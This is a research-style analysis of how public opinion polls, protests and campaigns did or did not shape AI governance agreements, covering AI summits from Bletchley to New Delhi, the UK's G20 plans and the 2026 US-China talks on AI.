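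In the statistical analysis, each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14%, but had no clear effect on choosing a multinational partnership. Each extra point of importance given to monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23%. The same people may therefore favor different institutions depending on whether the American debate is about safety or China.

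How much priority Americans seem to give AI leadership depends heavily on the scale a pollster uses. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 thought it extremely or very important that their country lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and many of them might have scored it 6 or 7 out of 10 in RAND's survey, so Pew's figure does not show a fall from RAND's 72%. Comparisons within the Pew sample are more reliable. Leadership was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, and to 56% of people over 65 and 26% of those under 30.

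In the same survey, 36% thought China was ahead in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and majorities in 11 of them placed China ahead, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Such beliefs can make the lack of an agreement look better or worse. An American who thinks China is winning may welcome a limit that binds both countries, or may see it as a trick to keep the United States behind.

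### What happens when the question names a price

Well before the current summits, researchers were studying how talk of an AI race with China affects public opinion. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, based on a survey of 2,000 Americans. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, describes an experiment in that survey. All the respondents in the experiment read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, and some then read a short news article. In one version, a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to catastrophic war. In a third, Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all people.

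Respondents then judged two statements, one in favor of investing more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and the other in favor of cooperating with China even if the United States lost some of its advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were barely correlated. Only the Musk article, which raised the fear of a war, made a clear difference. It lowered agreement with military investment by 27% but did not measurably increase support for cooperation.

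Recent polls give a better idea of the trade-offs people would accept, although organisations with a stake in the debate produced some of them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the institute's own online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling company Change Research conducted and published under its own name. *AI Governance* was published by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes new ways of overseeing AI and says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate money. Its pollster, Forbes Tate Partners, surveyed 2,036 Americans online between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios.

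| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| AI Policy Institute | Coordinating with allies on standards | 55% for, 26% against |
| Change Research | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Fathom | Slowing work on AGI until people understand the risks | 83% for |
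| Fathom | International cooperation | 47% for |
| Fathom | International cooperation, with the US giving up some control | 34% for |
| Fathom | International coordination on AGI, or full US control | 49% to 41% for coordination |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Support for slowing its development is overwhelming when the poll question mentions no downside. Support falls below half when the question mentions other countries, and to about a third when slowing down would require Americans to give something up.

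The Change Research result seems to point the other way, because most voters still wanted stricter rules when the question mentioned China. Even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it. But those voters were judging rules that Americans would make for themselves. Such rules risked America's lead, whereas Fathom's respondents were also considering giving other countries a say. Voters did care about the competition, since Change Research had found in March 2025 that most wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

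The Change Research poll also does not measure how much mentioning China changes people's answers. To do that, the company would have had to ask a random half of its sample the same question without the reference to China.

Fathom's 34% comes closest to showing how people would vote on a treaty, because every binding agreement takes some control away from the countries that join. But it probably understates support, because Fathom told people what the United States would lose and not what it would gain, such as matching limits on Chinese developers. Supporters of a real treaty would emphasize those gains. When Fathom made people choose between coordination and full American control, more chose coordination, though Republicans favoured national control.

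In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Republicans and Democrats differed little on most safety rules. They differed more on questions involving foreign rivals, with 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supporting export controls on AI. The 55% result on coordination came from a question about allies, so it is weak evidence of how people would view a deal with Beijing.

### Military AI

An agreement on weapons might seem the easiest to sell, since few people want machines deciding whom to kill. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale of 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system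 that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

The autonomous defence system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average score fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. In every country, people were more comfortable with the three uses that did not involve killing. The difference was largest in the European countries and smaller in China and Taiwan, where people were more favourable to military AI in general.

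People give firmer answers when asked directly about human control. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 American adults, published by ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Support was 81% among both Republicans and Democrats. Yet Americans in the nine-country survey did not rate the autonomous system below the midpoint. Perhaps people find the principle harder to apply when the machine is defending their own soldiers.

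A ban on fully autonomous killing would therefore have more public support than wider limits on military AI. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether people objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. Those who objected were less favourable to the autonomous system, but their average rating of all six uses hardly differed from that of other people. The strongest predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views about the use of force.

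The researchers had also expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but those people were slightly more supportive. They suggest that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may not want to face an enemy that has it when they do not. Alternatively, people who pay attention to AI may see both its risks and its uses. The survey cannot separate these explanations. If the first is right, campaigners who warn how dangerous AI is may increase support for the arms race they want to stop, unless they also persuade people that the other side would accept limits.

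### Does AI decide votes?

By the autumn of 2026, worry about AI was widespread in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) introduced a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. In the poll, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

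That order of priorities should encourage supporters of an agreement. But it ranks only goals within AI policy, so it doesn't show how much AI matters to voters compared with other issues. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that is as much a prediction about other people as a statement of their own priorities.

Opinion has also moved slowly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that in February and March, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in June and July, 68% did. Each survey had about 1,300 respondents, so the 3-point rise could easily be chance. Among Republicans the share went from 53% to 58%, also within the margin of error.

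AI is unlikely to move many votes while voters see little difference between the parties on it. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so voters worried about it had no obvious party to choose. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of the issue, but people who dislike a president tend to disapprove of his record on most subjects.

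AI featured most clearly in the November midterms as a local issue. Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that data centres had become prominent in major races. A candidate can oppose a data centre for its effects on the neighbourhood without taking a position on a treaty, so even if such candidates did well, a senator could not conclude that voters would reward support for international limits. Opposition to data centres could still affect the talks indirectly. If it made computing power scarcer and more expensive in the United States, a limit that also binds China would become more valuable to Washington.

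### From polls to win-sets

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a ban depended on the alternative. When voters had to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% did. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell from 57% to 38% once voters could choose data centres with safety rules instead. A campaigner could truthfully quote either figure for the temporary ban, but a ratifier has to know whether failed talks would leave AI unregulated or lead each country to write its own standards. People who expect good national rules anyway have less reason to accept an imperfect treaty, which makes the win-set smaller.

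Polls are more useful for comparing possible versions of an agreement than for predicting whether one would pass. They suggest that Americans would more readily accept coordinated national rules than an international body that could overrule the US government, and that describing a deal as a safety measure would increase support. Negotiators can use these findings even if voters take little notice of an agreement, because senators who fear attack ads want to know which clauses the ads would target.

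The people who approve agreements may also differ from the average respondent. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 who had none of these. The well-off group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points smaller, but the two groups' views of international rules did not clearly differ. If politicians think like the well-off group, they will be less inclined than the public to give up innovation for safety. US Senate approval of a treaty depends on opinion in the states of the least willing senators, and a sample of one or two thousand Americans is far too small to measure that.

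In China, the public's preference for national rules could constrain the leadership or simply reflect what it has told people. Beijing has promoted state control of AI at home for years, and respondents in an authoritarian country may also give the answer that seems safest. The survey cannot show whether respondents would object if Xi Jinping signed an international agreement and the state media praised it.

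## Has public pressure changed what governments signed at multilateral AI summits?

Polls show what people want from an AI agreement, but diplomats don't need voters' approval for a summit text. To show that the public influenced one, we need evidence that a draft, vote or government position changed, and a participant's account or a document linking the change to public pressure. The European Parliament's rejection of ACTA meets both conditions, because people who worked on the issue in Brussels credited the protests with winning over undecided members.

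The test will miss some real influence. Ministers seldom admit that public pressure changed their minds, and they may drop an unpopular idea before anyone writes a draft. Reagan's private remark to Shultz about arms control remaining "an issue" became public only later, and Britain keeps most government files closed for about 20 years. But campaigners have an incentive to claim credit, so a protest shortly before a decision is not enough to show that it influenced the outcome.

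| Summit | Main result | Who stayed out | Campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | No government that attended | A few protesters and an open letter |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement by 27 countries and the EU, and pledges by 16 companies | China, from the ministers' statement | Small protests in several countries |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement by about 60 countries | United States and United Kingdom | Small protests, a counter-summit and an official consultation |
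| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration by nearly 90 countries and organisations | Neither of the two leading AI powers | A protest about trade |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The first summit followed warnings from experts. In March 2023 thousands of people, many of them researchers, signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. In late May the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said in response that such reports would concern people and that he wanted to reassure them, and about a week later he announced the summit.

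Sunak was thinking about public worry, but hardly anyone had organised to express it. According to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), two people came to the first protest by PauseAI UK, which wants to halt the development of more advanced AI. The protest took place outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023.

A few PauseAI supporters stood outside Bletchley Park during the summit. More substantial criticism came from over 100 organisations, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, which complained in an open letter that the summit had shut out the workers and communities AI was already affecting. The declaration mentions bias, privacy and human rights, but earlier international texts on AI had used similar language, and officials had already done most of the drafting when the letter appeared two days before the summit opened. No negotiator is known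 to have credited the letter with changing the declaration.

At Seoul, ministers agreed to work on defining the level at which an AI system's risks would become severe. China took part in their meeting but did not sign, for reasons that remain unclear. The company pledges went further than the governments' texts. Sixteen developers promised to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

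The promise to stop at a certain level of risk more likely came from the companies than from protesters, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their own frameworks of this kind before the summit. The promise is a little like the pause that PauseAI wanted. The group had held protests in several countries the week before the summit, with about 20 people outside the British technology ministry.

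PauseAI had no part in writing the Seoul commitments, but they later gave its campaigners a standard that legislators could hold a company to. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a detailed safety report until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them.

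### Why two governments refused the Paris statement

France, which chaired the Paris summit with India, wanted to discuss investment and the public benefits of AI as well as its risks. The summit statement called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable. A draft leaked beforehand, and safety campaigners objected that it barely mentioned severe dangers. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the 2023 letter, urged governments not to sign. The final text did not meet these objections.

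Other critics met at a counter-summit in a Paris theatre, where the speakers were more worried about jobs, journalism and culture. The organisers of the official summit had given the public a formal way to contribute, which few diplomatic meetings do, and more than 10,000 people took part online. No published account identifies a sentence that this consultation added to or removed from the signed text, so it has not been shown to have changed what governments signed.

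A British government spokesperson said the government had refused to sign because the text did not provide enough "practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States' lead. The American government did not publish a list of objections, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the statement's title were also unlikely to appeal to an administration that was cutting diversity and climate programmes.

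A change of government explains the American refusal well. Joe Biden's administration had signed the texts at Bletchley and Seoul. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit and cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. Americans had elected him mostly because of issues other than AI, and their opinions on AI had not changed noticeably in the meantime.

The same explanation doesn't work for Britain, where Labour had taken office in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the most powerful models. Britain's stated reasons are not fully convincing either, because it accepted the New Delhi declaration a year later even though national security was covered no more fully in that text. One Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had "little strategic room" except to follow the United States. Three days after the Paris summit, the government renamed its AI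 Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, in line with the new US administration's priorities.

UKAI, a trade body for British AI firms, cautiously welcomed the decision and hoped to keep working closely with American partners. Its support does not show that firms lobbied for the decision, and they may not have needed to, because the government already wanted American investment. The influence of business is better documented in Brussels. Chatham House lists industry pressure among the reasons for the EU's shift from safety towards competitiveness, along with fear of an American backlash and worry about growth.

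Safety campaigners and the British government made similar complaints that the Paris statement included too little about danger, but this does not show that the campaigners influenced the government. No minister said they had, and the campaigners wanted a stronger agreement, while the government was content to have none.

### New Delhi

Governments avoided another split in New Delhi by agreeing to a less demanding declaration. It dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary projects, such as sharing tools and widening access to computing power. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration created none, so the United States was able to accept it.

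Domestic demands for growth probably did influence this result. According to Chatham House, many developing countries prioritise access to computing power and data over writing their own rules, and depend on the United States or China for the technology. Middle powers have become less willing to pursue strict rules because they fear being cut off from the best systems. Securing investment in data centres would also please more voters than securing a safety clause.

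The protest that attracted the most attention was about India's trade deal with the United States, not the declaration. Members of the youth wing of the opposition Congress party took off their shirts inside the venue. Protesters can get television coverage at a summit whatever their cause, so counting protests at summits would exaggerate the pressure on governments over AI.

### Military AI

Governments discuss military AI at a separate series of meetings called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action at the first meeting, in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number accepted a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States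 nor China did.

The text in Spain was modest and had no legal force. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries move ahead. Reuters also reported that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. Britain does not always follow the United States. This time it signed, along with France and Germany, when the United States did not.

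Government support for the REAIM texts fell by almost half in eighteen months, while polls continued to show that people want humans to control lethal force. Fear of rivals and a change of president explain the fall better than anything the public did.

Campaigners have concentrated on the United Nations instead. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in April 2013, wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Several of its founders had worked on the campaign against landmines, which produced a treaty that the largest military powers never joined. Governments held an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in May 2014 and began formal talks in 2017. The campaign's best claim to influence is that it helped get governments to discuss the subject, since few diplomats had taken any interest in it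 before campaigners and a UN human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, raised it.

Governments found it much easier to agree to talks on autonomous weapons than to agree on a treaty. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single opponent can block them, as Russia has repeatedly done. Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In December 2023 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, asking the UN secretary-general to collect the views of governments, civil society, scientists and industry. This gave campaigners a documented place in the process but no power over its result.

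The United States clearly changed its position in the later votes. It supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but voted against the next one, which the Assembly's disarmament committee passed by 156 to 5 in November 2025. This change meets the first half of the test but fails the second, because the American government had changed while the campaign and its arguments had stayed much the same.

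### Geneva, Dumfries House and the G20

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, was set up to produce a summary by its chairs, so there was no negotiated text for the public to influence. When UN members do negotiate a text, they work by consensus. Chatham House notes that critics of earlier UN agreements, including the Global Digital Compact of 2024, complained that consensus reduced those agreements to the lowest common denominator.

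The AI for Good summit, a UN event with exhibitions and robots, took place in Geneva the same week. It drew a record number of visitors, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). The visitors showed public interest in AI but were not asking governments to sign anything.

In September King Charles III met the leaders of AI companies at Dumfries House in Scotland. He told them that humanity was "anxiously" seeking reassurance about its future (IBTimes UK, *King Charles Meets AI Leaders, Saying Humanity Is 'Anxiously' Seeking Reassurance*, 2026). The Dumfries House Principles, a set of company principles, followed in December.

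The King's remark links the meeting to public anxiety more directly than anything in the summit declarations. But he made it months before the principles appeared, so it cannot show that public anxiety changed their wording. The King also cannot ratify anything on his own judgement, and as with the Seoul pledges, it was the companies' approval that counted.

The G20, a group of large economies, had meanwhile moved towards lighter rules. In early September, its members agreed in North Carolina on principles for emerging technologies, backing policies meant to speed up innovation and investment, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Ahead of the December summit in Miami, Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) reported a White House official as saying that the United States, which held the presidency, would press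 other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

Three weeks after the North Carolina agreement, Andy Burnham, who had become British prime minister in July, promised to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI. He told reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Burnham planned to reassure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach, after Trump had called warnings of existential danger a "HOAX". In Putnam's terms, Burnham was shaping his proposal to fit the American win-set before bargaining began.

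### Did the London protests lead to Burnham's pledge?

The order of events rules out the simplest version of this claim. Burnham had made his promise two months before the larger London marches.

| Date in 2026 | Event in London, unless stated |
|---|---|
| February | More than 300 people march to the offices of Google and Meta |
| 15 September | PauseAI protests outside Downing Street |
| By 22 September | Burnham announces his G20 plan in New York |
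| 21 November | PauseAI marches to Downing Street, with between several hundred and about 1,000 people |
| 30 November | Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety |
| 5 December | Hundreds join the March Against The Machines |

Estimates of the November crowd differ. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS, and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) both put it at about 1,000. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reported only "hundreds". None of these reports cites a police count. Mills adds that PauseAI called the November march its largest yet. For the December march, both Mills and LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) reported hundreds.

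Even the highest of these figures is far below the 150,000 people whom police counted at the Berlin march against TTIP. The growth is more impressive, since PauseAI UK had started with two protesters three years earlier. Its demands had also changed. In February the marchers wanted company executives to support a pause. In November they asked the British government for something it could at least propose, a treaty that would stop the training of the most advanced models.

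The September protest is harder to dismiss, because it took place outside Burnham's office a week before he announced his plan. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in the preceding days, after stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings from researchers. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had publicly warned of extinction, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger had put the chance above 10% within a decade, a figure that protesters took to Downing Street, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).

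Burnham said that warnings from people who knew about AI had made him think again. The campaign's new supporters seem to have joined because of similar warnings. The protest and the pledge may therefore have had a common cause, in which case the pledge would probably have come without the protest. Alternatively, the sudden public interest may have made the warnings harder for a new prime minister to ignore. His remarks are consistent with both explanations.

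His position changed. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, he admitted that colleagues had first had to persuade him to give AI its own cabinet minister, and he was astonished by how much more important the issue had become in his four months in office. Some colleagues who knew more about technology mocked the remark in WhatsApp groups, evidently because they thought he should have noticed sooner. This suggests that some of the pressure on him came from inside his own party.

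The announcement on 30 November went further than the one in September. Speaking to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI and proposed four guardrails for the Manchester Compact. These would require that humans can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that the public can trust that AI is a force for good.

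This was nine days after the PauseAI march, but other events were closer in time. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) traces Burnham's concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies "over recent days". He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. It also discusses a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Investigations were still under way, but Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had made it possible. The statement does not mention the marches.

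The institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof existed that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Chatham House had argued that serious international rules might emerge only from a crisis, when doing nothing hurts politicians more than cooperating. An attack that took some welfare services offline was a small crisis of this kind, and it gave Burnham an example that voters could understand.

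The proposal's content gives little reason to think the marchers shaped it. None of the four guardrails would stop companies from training more powerful models. Burnham shares the campaigners' fear of losing control of AI but rejects, or at least leaves out, their remedy. Reagan treated the nuclear freeze campaign in much the same way.

The marchers also wanted different things, so a minister could satisfy either group without doing much for the other. PauseAI asks for an international treaty. Pull The Plug, which organised the December march with the environmental group Extinction Rebellion, is more concerned with data centres, surveillance, misinformation and the use of copyrighted work. It asks for democratic oversight and regulation by the British government, and its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* does not mention an international agreement.

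The government's plan may delay what Pull The Plug wants. Ministers intend to seek international agreement before introducing a British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger rules at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for other countries protects an industry that matters to the economy. Britain had 130,400 AI-related jobs in 2025, 51% more than a year earlier, according to a government study cited by Ciudad CCS. If the G20 cannot agree, ministers can blame other governments for the lack of progress.

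Parliament has been a more promising route for British campaigners than street protest. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two Houses had backed a call, organised by the London campaign group ControlAI, for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Their support is public, so a researcher can date and check it. They can also keep questioning ministers long after a march has ended. But they cannot make the government present a bill, and they have no vote on a G20 declaration.

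Burnham said that waiting until G20 leaders meet in November 2027 to make progress would be too late, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. These drafts will make the test for influence easier to apply. If a later version adds a limit on training, for example, and officials say that public demand made it necessary, campaigners will have a much stronger claim to influence than the timing of events supports now.

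### The next summit

Switzerland is to host the next meeting in the main summit series, in Geneva in 2027. British officials will be promoting the Manchester Compact in the G20 that year, so the two meetings may compete for governments' attention. The G20 has fewer members than the Geneva summit and leaves out most of the smaller countries that signed in New Delhi.

The Swiss government can endorse a summit declaration without asking voters, so hosting a summit will not give them a say over it. But if a treaty requires important new legislation, opponents can force a national referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Switzerland signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in March 2025, and its government plans to change Swiss law so that it can ratify. Swiss campaigners against the convention could then put the decision to voters, which no protester at an AI summit has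 been able to do.

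## What did public pressure do to the US–China talks on AI in 2026?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping needed no vote at home for anything they agreed about AI in 2026. Their meetings in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November each ended with soft commitments. Public alarm about AI grew quickly in the United States that autumn, but by then the two governments had already settled much of what they would announce.

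### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in May 2024, under Joe Biden, but issued no joint statement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The official dialogue then lapsed for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

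The idea of an emergency channel for AI was revived after the American company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, in spring 2026. Officials said that alarm about the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about such a channel, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would discuss how to keep such models away from "non-state actors".

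In Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would start a dialogue on AI. Trump sounded half-hearted about it afterwards, telling Fox News that "we want to have some guardrails" but that it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing.

The American and Chinese accounts of the meetings differ in what they include.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
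| Beijing, May | The official fact sheet omits AI, though Trump and Bessent discuss it in interviews | The Foreign Ministry announces an AI dialogue |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents, and agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" | An AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent reports agreement that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi calls for AI to stay under human control, with no mention of a military agreement |

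The White House's May fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm exports, benefits that Trump could show to American workers and farmers. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the AI dialogue two days later.

In July, Reuters' sources said the AI talks would be held in September, before Xi's visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The presidents accepted the alert channel five days later, but public statements omitted who would staff it and what would follow an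 alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes two pandas for Atlanta but not the coal purchases that the White House announced. It uses "AI" throughout, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". The Chinese and American militaries separately agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

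On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides in Shenzhen to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control.

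Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he worded the agreement in several ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The broadest version would cover a drone choosing a single target. The narrowest might cover only the decision to begin an attack, in which case armed forces could keep many autonomous weapons.

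Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only Xi's general view that AI must always remain under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account, and governments often leave things out of their summaries. But without a published text, neither side can point to an agreed definition of "major", and Xi would face few consequences at home for breaking a promise that Chinese state media had not reported.

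### Who heard the pressure in the United States

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, which brought the subject to many people who had not followed it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. The warnings reached the president, since he dismissed fears of existential danger as a "HOAX", but there is no sign that they changed his mind.

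The timing also suggests that public pressure did not cause the September result. Officials were discussing an emergency channel in May, and the two governments had planned the September talks by July. The idea for the channel predates the surge of public attention, though that attention may have made the channel more useful to announce.

On 14 November, campaigners marched for an international treaty on AI. The marches cannot explain most of the Shenzhen agenda, because Bessent had set it out four days earlier. Only the military pledge was new, and it extended an idea that Biden and Xi had accepted for nuclear weapons two years before. The White House did not propose a treaty, which would have needed 67 votes in a full Senate.

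Other campaigners targeted the companies. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued the leading AI developers, asking a court in San Francisco to stop them from building more advanced models. Chatbot subscribers had sued in September for nearly the opposite reason, alleging that company leaders who publicly supported a slowdown had made an illegal agreement among competitors. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

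A judge cannot approve or block an agreement with China, but a ruling that stopped American companies and left Chinese ones free to continue would make a limit on both more attractive to the US government. The nonprofits had filed their case only a week before the Shenzhen meeting, so it gave negotiators little reason to act yet.

| Pressure | Whom it reached | Their power over a deal |
|---|---|---|
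| Researchers' warnings | Trump, who dismissed them | He could approve or refuse it |
| Marches for a treaty | The public | None directly |
| Lawsuits | Judges | They could restrain companies |
| Opposition to data centres | Local officials and candidates | None directly |
| Industry election spending | Candidates for Congress | No vote on the 2026 commitments |
| Demands for tighter chip controls | Congress and the Commerce Department | They could limit what Trump had to offer |
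| Farmers' demand for exports | Trump | He could trade for it |

Opposition to data centres affected elections more than the marches did, but it was about local matters. In November 2025, Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility regulator after campaigning on electricity bills, in a state where data centres are raising demand for power. The White House responded to such complaints in 2026 with a voluntary pledge by technology companies to pay for the electricity they need. After the Beijing summit, Trump said that America led China in the AI race because he had let AI companies build their own power plants. People who oppose a data centre are in effect opposing that strategy, but nothing suggests that Trump brought their complaints to Xi.

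The AI industry spent heavily on the midterms but was divided. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes candidates who want stricter state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress that supports candidates who favour safeguards. Much of the fight was over whether Congress should override state AI laws. Members of Congress backed by either side could influence a future treaty, but they had no vote on an incident channel.

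### Chips, farmers and a divided party

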